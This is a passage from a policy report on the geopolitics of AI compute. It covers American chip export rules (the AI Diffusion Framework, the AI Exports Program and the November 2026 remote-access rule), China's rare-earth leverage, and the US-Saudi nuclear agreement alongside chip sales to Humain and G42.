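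These contracts give the companies predictable supplies of low-carbon electricity and a claim on plants that competitors also want. They may also help a company win permission to build, because officials worry about shortages and higher bills. But even if all four sellers delivered everything, they would provide only about 4.4 gigawatts, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030.

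The companies are customers of the firms that own the reactors, so they don't gain control over nuclear technology. The reactor firms themselves need regulators' approval and enriched uranium. Kairos's design needs uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and Russia was long the only commercial supplier. The contracts could still affect other countries by helping American companies keep more of their compute in the United States.

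### Research on the gap between countries

In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in shared data centres, where companies rent space for their own machines, according to the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

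*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, estimates how such differences will affect incomes. Its model of the world economy accounts for how much of each country's economy AI could affect, how well prepared the country is to use it, and how easily it can get the necessary data and technology. The study found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap but did not close it. The result depends partly on the model's assumption that poor countries start with less preparation and access. The gap is a projection, and nobody has yet observed it in growth figures.

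UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, measured readiness more directly in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. It ranked 170 countries by their digital networks, skills, research, industry and access to finance. Rich countries ranked highest, but Brazil, China, India and the Philippines ranked higher than their incomes would predict. UNCTAD also found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for about 40 percent of corporate research spending worldwide. That figure covers research on all technologies, not just AI.

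The UN Development Programme (UNDP) drew together research on people, economies and government in Asia and the Pacific in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025). It estimated that AI could raise the region's annual growth by about two percentage points. Its main warning was that AI could reverse the long narrowing of the gap between rich and poor countries, because they start with such different skills, networks and institutions. Like the IMF's model, this is a forecast, and it depends heavily on what governments do.

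None of the three studies isolates the effect of having data centres at home, because skills, electricity and internet connections vary along with compute. A country that lacks all of these would not catch up by acquiring one large data centre.

### Renting compute from Kenya

Qhala, a Kenyan start-up founded by a former Google engineer, has been building a language model for African languages with compute that it rents outside Africa. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster, according to the NZ Herald. Renting has let Qhala develop its model without its own data centre, but with slower connections. Companies that rent abroad may also face high prices and foreign laws.

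Building locally would help only some of these companies. Cassava expected its five planned data centres to meet 10 to 20 percent of Africa's demand for AI compute, and at least 3,000 start-ups had expressed interest in using them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said unreliable electricity made it hard to close the gap in Africa. A government with a limited budget might do more good by spending on power lines and training, which are useful even if its companies keep renting.

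One argument is that using AI matters more than hosting it. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs of a domestic data centre against its benefits. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that countries which fail to use AI widely risk losing competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and found that the countries that gained most were the ones that spread new technologies through the whole economy, whether or not they led in inventing them.

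Data on AI use offer some support. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world despite its enormous lead in compute. The figure for Singapore was 61 percent. Microsoft sells AI services and inferred much of this from activity on its own products, but the difference is too large for measurement error alone to explain. However, these figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much a country gains from it.

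Singapore is also rich and well connected, and it hosts many data centres, so it does not show that a poor country can do as well by renting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the delay in sending a question to a distant data centre hardly matters for most present uses of AI, though it could for robots, driverless cars and live translation.

They nevertheless favour hosting, because a government can bargain more easily with a company that has already invested in its territory. It can tax the company, require it to work with local partners and insist that some data stay in the country. They suggest that even a host with a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. Using that power would make foreign companies slow to build there again. A country with one small data centre does not have this power, because the owner could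 move the work elsewhere.

The stronger argument for hosting data centres locally is that access to foreign ones could be cut off, a risk that figures on everyday use do not measure. Local data centres only partly reduce this risk, because their chips also come from abroad. Kenya's president, William Ruto, made a state visit to Washington in 2024, but several months later the Biden administration left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

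## American rules for exporting AI chips and systems

The list that left out Kenya was part of the AI Diffusion Framework, a plan the Biden administration published in January 2025 to ration advanced chips among most of the world's countries. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, before it took effect, and began promoting complete American AI systems to foreign buyers. Both policies rely on American control over the best AI chips and aim to keep other countries using American technology. In November 2026 the United States also brought back some limits on who may buy the chips. China, the main target of these limits, has discouraged its companies from buying American chips and has used its control over rare earths to win concessions.

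### Three groups of countries

The United States began banning sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still get them through smugglers or rent them in other countries. The AI diffusion framework therefore extended licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three groups, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
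|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

American cloud companies could get a general permit to build in middle-group countries if they kept at least 50 percent of their AI compute in the United States and 75 percent in the first group as a whole. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country, so a company with a million H100-equivalents could install at most 70,000 in India. The industry as a whole already met the first two requirements, so they would mainly have stopped companies from moving their compute abroad later.

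To get the permit, a company had to meet 19 requirements on matters such as staff vetting, record-keeping and the disposal of old chips. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, inferred that the United States wanted to keep the training of leading models at home and in trusted countries, shut China out, and make other countries depend on American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

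### Malaysia under the framework

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Assuming an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, Malaysia's whole allocation would have needed 70 megawatts, about 4 percent of the planned AI capacity.

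Malaysian companies had two ways to get more. A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. A company could also apply for a special permit to import up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, enough for about 450 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The company would have needed approval from four American government departments and would have had to reduce its reliance on Chinese suppliers. The United States also "strongly encouraged" applicants to obtain a formal assurance from their own government first.

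American cloud companies could bring in their own chips, but only within the 7 percent limit. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the limit.

CSIS thought that Malaysian owners with loans to repay would lease their buildings to American cloud companies rather than wait for a permit. Malaysia would still have hosted data centres, but American companies would have controlled more of the chips in them. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027, and the framework would have put such arrangements at risk.

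The cap was a fixed amount of computing power, so the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. Malaysia's allowance would have stayed the same through 2027 while countries in the first group bought as much as they could afford.

### Why the framework was withdrawn

American companies and partner governments protested. The framework split the European Union by placing Germany and France in the first group and Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states in the middle one. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the framework. They warned that buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block.

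In May, days before companies were due to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, called the rules "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said they would hold back American innovation. CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably keep and expand the framework, because it suited his "America First" policy and gave him something to bargain with. The new administration shared the aim of American dominance but preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. In November 2026, for example, it agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

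### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025 to promote exports of American AI technology. The Commerce Department launched the resulting programme on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. One aim of the order, as quoted by CyberScoop, is for American technologies, standards and "governance models" to be adopted worldwide.

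The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a customer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers:

- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for uses such as health care, farming or government

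An American-led consortium of companies offers each package. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, though the department can accept less. This target is demanding because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. American owners must normally control the AI model, and the package may not include Chinese companies or Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country.

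American diplomats and trade officials present the approved packages to foreign buyers. A consortium may also get referrals to government lenders and faster review of its export licences. The department does not promise any consortium a licence, a loan or a sale.

The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department approved 33 consortia with 19 different leaders, including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The package led by Salesforce, an American software company, combines its own cloud system and AI models with other companies' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list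 of 33 consortia* (2026). A second application route, for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November. These applicants need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the programme would make the United States "the indispensable engine" of advanced AI for its partners, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). The framework would have made countries reliant on the United States by limiting their other options, while the export programme tries to do so by making the American option easier to buy.

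### New limits in November 2026

On 15 November 2026, a day before the Commerce Department approved the consortia, its Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally repealed the framework but introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. American companies are exempt if they report what they send. A Malaysian company therefore needs Washington's permission to buy chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without a licence.

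The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to obtain American chips if it will provide companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit, which works out to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The limit does not apply to systems that recommend products or videos on online shops and social networks, so ByteDance may be able to keep using foreign data centres for some of TikTok's work.

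Malaysia responded before the rule was public. On 12 November its government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The bureau has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

### Whether limits push buyers to China

The senators' warning about Chinese substitutes is hard to test because the framework never took effect, but it was probably exaggerated for chips. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and that China would need most of its chips at home. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The United States had just warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could bring heavy penalties,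 so weak Chinese exports may reflect American pressure as well as scarce supply. By Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so foreign buyers have few Chinese chips to switch to.

The warning is more convincing for AI models. China's open-weight models are free to download, and an export licence cannot stop people who already have a copy from using it. CSIS also suggested that middle-group countries might work together on simpler chips of their own, good enough for everyday uses of AI but not for training the most advanced models. The senators had mentioned this possibility only briefly. CSIS expected it to happen slowly, as governments came to see that controls aimed at China could also be used against them.

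### A European view of the packages

The export programme faces the opposite objection, that it will make buyers too dependent. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, considers two interpretations. On the first, the administration has no clear plan and may take credit for sales that companies would have made anyway. On the second, the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy. The United States could refuse to sell restricted chips unless a country also bought American cloud services, models and applications, or it could offer concessions on other matters in return for those purchases. GPPi thinks the truth lies between the two.

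GPPi expects the main targets to be large developing countries where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia now also need licences. The same department can therefore delay an ordinary purchase and speed up an approved package, which would give buyers a strong reason to choose the package.

GPPi argues that European countries cannot end all their dependence on American technology and should decide which parts matter most. They could support suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese, at greater cost and with less capable systems for now. Some European companies, including Nokia, Siemens and SAP, have shown interest in joining the consortia, which might win them more business abroad. The exception for national champions could let the French company Mistral supply the model in a package for France, though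 it would still depend on American partners for other layers.

A complete package, like those Rosatom sells, gives the supplier more leverage than a single product would. But Rosatom's customers also get very cheap state loans, while the American programme so far promises only referrals to lenders. By Wagner's reasoning, there is little sign yet that the United States is giving up income to gain influence. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A programme that only approves such deals will add little to American influence or to other countries' dependence.

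### American chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the reasoning for such sales in July, when the government let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip. He said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

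From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) attributes these figures to a House of Representatives committee. Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, though both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The 879,000 approved chips are more than 17 times the number of H100s that the framework would have allocated to Malaysia for three years, although some may be less powerful than H100s.

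EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips China received. Beijing had its own reasons to limit that number. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in its chips and told large companies to stop ordering one model made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were refusing entry to Nvidia's H200 chips. Later that month it reported that the Chinese government had approved a first batch.

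China's AI companies need more compute now, but every Nvidia chip they buy takes a sale from Huawei and keeps their engineers working with Nvidia's software. By limiting purchases, the Chinese government accepts slower progress in the short term so that a future cut-off would do less harm.

### Rare earths as a counter-chokepoint

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and nearly all of the heavier, scarcer kinds. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop work. China and the United States reached a truce in June, and in early July the United States lifted its recent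 restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

On 9 October 2025, China went further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States had done much the same in December 2024, when, according to Rhodium Group, it claimed authority over some foreign chipmaking tools that contained even a single American chip. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, China suspended its October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export bans to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

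Twice in 2025, the United States eased technology controls as part of a settlement over rare earths. Both negotiations also covered tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much of the easing was due to rare earths. But China's threat was severe and could take effect quickly, because many factories held only a few weeks' supply. India, by contrast, could keep Tarapur running for years by using its fuel more slowly. New mines and refineries outside China will weaken the threat, but most will take years to build.

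### Have the controls slowed China?

Most of the evidence that the controls have worked concerns chips. The controls have kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of Chinese factories. According to figures CSIS cited in 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion calculations a second, while Nvidia's best chip performed 2,250 trillion. CSIS also cited an Epoch AI survey in which only two of 263 AI models with known hardware used Ascend chips. DeepSeek said its limited access to chips was a serious obstacle. American officials expected the gap to widen as Nvidia's newer chips spread. The gap in total compute has widened, with the American share of the world's new AI compute rising in the first half of 2026.

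Chinese models are the main evidence on the other side. DeepSeek charged customers about 4 percent as much for its January 2025 model as OpenAI did for o1, a model of similar ability. By August 2026, according to GPPi, several Chinese open-weight models were competing near the technological frontier. Chinese companies had responded to the shortage by learning to do more with each chip. The controls also had gaps, since the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service the machines already in Chinese factories. The main Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, reportedly doubled the share of working chips on its Ascend production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year.

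DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears, because its early results came partly from training on Nvidia H800s, American chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. CSIS traces China's push for self-sufficiency to American sanctions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2019, so the controls alone did not cause it.

The controls have almost certainly left China with less compute than it would otherwise have, but they have not kept its developers far behind. The shortage probably matters more for serving many customers and running many experiments than for producing one good model. How long the shortage lasts depends partly on the supply of memory. Huawei relied on specialised memory from South Korea, and the United States restricted that supply in December 2024. News of the plan had leaked six months earlier, which gave Huawei time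 to stockpile the memory. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will need Chinese suppliers to make a replacement in large quantities.

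## Reactors and AI chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The United States restricts AI chips for China but has agreed to sell them to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two Gulf monarchies that also want American nuclear technology. In 2009 the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for a nuclear agreement. Saudi Arabia refused to do the same, and after more than ten years of talks it signed an agreement in July 2026 that could eventually let it enrich uranium. Both countries have had to turn away from Chinese suppliers to get AI chips, but neither has had to give up any AI capability.

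### What a 123 agreement requires

A 123 agreement permits nuclear trade without committing anyone to buy or sell. The Arms Control Association lists the nine conditions the law sets. A partner without nuclear weapons must protect its nuclear material against theft, keep everything it receives out of military use and let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. It must also accept permanent inspections and American consent rights.

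The law does not require a partner to give up enrichment. The American consent right covers only uranium under the agreement, so a country could still enrich its own uranium in its own plant. American officials use the term "gold standard" for the stricter promise never to enrich or reprocess at all. According to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026), only the agreements with the UAE and Taiwan met this standard, out of 26 in force in September 2026.

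An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days, unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of each chamber. The president can also exempt a country from one of the conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, as it did for India in 2008.

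### The Emirati promise of 2009

The UAE promised to buy its enriched fuel abroad and accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement with the IAEA. It could then buy a plant containing American technology, and it chose a South Korean one. The plant's four reactors, at Barakah, now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The promise cost the UAE little commercially because, as Menton notes, most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it, and four reactors would hardly justify an enrichment plant. The UAE's agreement also lets it ask for a revision if the United States gives another country in the region more generous terms, and the Saudi agreement may now give it grounds to do so.

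### What Saudi Arabia wanted

Saudi Arabia approved a nuclear plan in 2017 that included two large power reactors. It has sought bids from Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO to build them at Duwaiheen, near the borders with Qatar and the UAE. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in 2019 that the kingdom also wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

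The commercial case for Saudi enrichment is weak. The kingdom has no power reactor to fuel, and a joint survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described its known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Critics suspect another motive because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, and the Arms Control Association found no evidence that it has broken the treaty.

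### Published terms and reported ones

The Trump administration published the main agreement, the safeguards agreement and part of its assessment of the risks, but kept two side letters confidential. Press reports describe further terms that may be in those letters, but only the two governments and Congress can check them.

| Subject | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026: published text | Saudi Arabia, 2026: press reports |
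|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible with American consent, after a two-year joint study | Possible without the United States after ten years if the study goes against it |
| Highest level | None | 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a second study | No further detail |
| Enrichment plant | None | No transfer of secret American design data | American-run and closed to Saudi staff |
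| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Bilateral safeguards at sites used for cooperation with the United States | No further detail |
| Suppliers | No commitment to American companies | "Qualified suppliers" | Exclusive rights for American suppliers |

Under the published text, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" once the joint study is complete. The study must consider proliferation, inspection and cost, and it also covers conversion, the step before enrichment. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, considers the inclusion of conversion important because a country with a conversion plant could supply a secret enrichment site. Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, had criticised the agreement based on earlier press reports.

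The study begins when the agreement takes effect. If that happens in mid-December 2026, the study should end about five weeks before the next American president takes office, so a later administration will probably make the decision. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was "no reason in the near term" to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia.

The 5 percent limit suits ordinary reactor fuel but offers less protection than it appears to. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 20 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent, 5 kg at 20 percent, or 1.1 kg at the 90 percent typical of weapons. A plant that reaches 5 percent has therefore removed most of the unwanted material. The Washington research institute FDD (2026) makes the same point in terms of effort. Starting from 20 percent, a small hidden plant could quickly enrich uranium to weapons grade, so the possible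 second study worries even some analysts who find the rest of the text reassuring.

### The closed plant and the ten-year wait

According to press reports, if the study favours enrichment, the United States could build and run a "black box" plant on Saudi soil and exclude Saudi staff from it. The Biden administration reportedly offered an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia in 2023, before this agreement, according to Just Security.

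FDD points out that the published agreement contains no black-box terms. Nephew replies that the ban on transferring "restricted data", a legal category that includes secret enrichment technology, has much the same effect, because Americans could not legally tell the Saudis how the process works. The ban would not prevent leaks or the use of force, however. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi officials could learn about the technology during the joint study or while preparing declarations to the IAEA, and that the kingdom could seize the plant if relations broke down. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box.

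*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium alone or with another country after ten years if the study does not support enrichment. A finding against enrichment would then only delay it, and would leave the United States with less control over the eventual plant than a finding in favour would.

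Nephew and others argue that the United States has an effective veto because Saudi Arabia agrees to work with approved suppliers on every part of the fuel cycle. The veto would last only as long as that commitment, and it is unclear from the published text how long any exclusive arrangement runs.

### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

Ordinary IAEA safeguards concentrate on places where a country has declared nuclear material. In the early 1990s, the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea showed how much these inspections could miss. The Additional Protocol, finished in 1997, also lets inspectors visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and ask for access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom have ratified an Additional Protocol. Menton counts only two American nuclear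 partners without one, Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system.

Saudi officials have objected that the protocol could let non-Muslims into Islam's holy sites, according to *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of expert views from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. The US and Saudi governments instead signed a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA will carry out if its board approves. Saudi Arabia must list the "covered sites" where it cooperates with the United States, describe the buildings there and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Inspectors can visit these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there.

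If inspectors heard that a workshop elsewhere in the kingdom was making centrifuge parts, the protocol would allow them to ask to go there. The bilateral agreement would only require the two governments to consult the IAEA about what to do next if visits to covered sites did not settle the matter. The IAEA could demand a special inspection under its ordinary safeguards, but it has hardly ever used that power.

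One contributor to the Columbia collection thinks this gap could be a "fatal flaw", while another says that the bilateral agreement contains the protocol's core elements. The second view is reasonable for the sites the agreement covers, but countries that have tried to build bombs in secret have usually done so at undeclared sites, where the agreement adds very little. It also doesn't cover plants that other suppliers might build, so the value of the inspections depends on Saudi Arabia continuing to buy from American suppliers.

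If Saudi Arabia broke the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and ask for its equipment and material back. But it would need Saudi help to remove used fuel or dismantle a reactor, so the threat to end further supplies would matter more than the right to reclaim what it had already supplied.

### American companies or Russian and Chinese ones

The administration promised American jobs, exports and "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Supporters add that Saudi Arabia will probably build reactors anyway. If Russia or China supplied them, the United States would have no consent rights and would know much less about the programme. A reactor also brings decades of training, maintenance and contact between regulators, which one of the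 Columbia experts calls a "hundred-year hug".

This is a strong argument for selling reactors but a weak one for offering enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole lifetime, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of that fuel. As members of the NSG, Russia and China are also supposed to require the Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, before transferring enrichment technology. An American exception would make it easier for them to drop that requirement.

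The commercial benefits are also less certain than the administration suggests. "Qualified suppliers" include companies that hold or have applied for licences from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and companies with funding or authorisation from the Department of Energy, but the two governments can add others by written agreement. Westinghouse is the most likely American seller, though Saudi Arabia has not announced an order. If the kingdom chose KEPCO instead, Westinghouse would still collect its fee and supply all the fuel under the reported terms of its settlement with the Koreans. The Arms Control Association notes that the Bush administration also promised reactor sales when it negotiated with India.

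FDD expects Turkey and Egypt, and possibly Qatar and Oman, to demand similar terms. South Korea is already negotiating with Washington over an enrichment programme, after President Trump dropped long-standing American opposition to one in November 2025. The Saudi agreement cannot have caused that change, but the two cases suggest that American policy on enrichment now depends more on the partner than on a general rule.

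### Congress and the Abraham Accords

On 23 July 2026, the day after the Saudi minister signed the agreement, Trump complicated its passage by posting that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE, Bahrain and other countries recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords. Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (Gardner, 2026) reports that an American official repeated the condition at that time.

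Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted the demand. It has long said it would recognise Israel only if there were a path to a Palestinian state. Trump could still delay the agreement or individual exports, but he made his demand after both ministers had signed, when he had less to offer in return.

Opposition in Congress came from both parties. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, once co-wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and give up enrichment. The bill failed, but a law for the 2020 fiscal year requires the president to explain to Congress any agreement without the protocol. The administration sent that explanation in November 2025.

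On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the agreement. Three Republicans joined the Democrats, and one Democrat was absent through illness, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). With the absent senator's vote, the motion would have tied and still failed. The Republican John Kennedy called the idea that the Saudis would use the programme peacefully "an adorable thought". The 30-year agreement was still due to take effect on 14 December.

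Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and that the resolution's sponsors plan to return to the issue when the new Congress meets. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects that they could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

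Congress could let the agreement go ahead with conditions, rather than block it or accept it as written. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* argues for approval with steps to limit the danger. Congress previously let a 123 agreement with China go ahead but made export licences depend on a certificate that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions. The Arms Control Association suggests that Congress could likewise make exports to Saudi Arabia conditional on the Additional Protocol. Such a law would probably need the president's signature, but it would let American companies compete for the reactors while giving Saudi Arabia a reason to accept inspections it has so far refused.

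### Chips for Humain and G42

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for reactors and AI at the same time. On 18 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to the White House, the two governments declared their nuclear talks complete and signed a partnership on AI, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements* (2025). A day later, the U.S. Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies: Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family.

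At CSIS's conversion rate, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Framework would have allotted to either country over three years, but it is small compared with what the two countries plan to build. In May 2025, G42 and its American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. If each GB300 uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and network, G42's 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the total. The rest of the campus depends on further American licences.

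G42 is building the first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to run it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the two governments were discussing 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. On those terms, the UAE would own the land and buildings and supply the power, but American companies would control most of the computing.

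Microsoft was operating in the UAE well before that. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre.

### Security conditions and Chinese equipment

AI chips for both countries have needed American export licences since 2023, mainly because American officials feared that the chips would end up in China or that Chinese companies would use them remotely. G42 was the main concern because it had Chinese investments and used Huawei equipment. Under American pressure, it sold its Chinese holdings and began removing the equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. Humain's chief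 executive later promised that his company would not buy from Huawei.

The Commerce Department said its November 2025 approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it published few details. The UAE promised to tighten its rules against diverting American technology and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

The American government has more practical control over these promises than over a nuclear agreement. If G42 let a Chinese company use its chips, the Commerce Department could refuse the next licence, and G42's hardware would fall behind within a year or two. But the chips it already had would keep working, and outsiders would find it harder to tell who is using a chip than whether a reactor is running. Customers can use the chips from another continent, and an inspector can't learn what they are doing by counting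 the chips in a building.

### Data centres in a war zone

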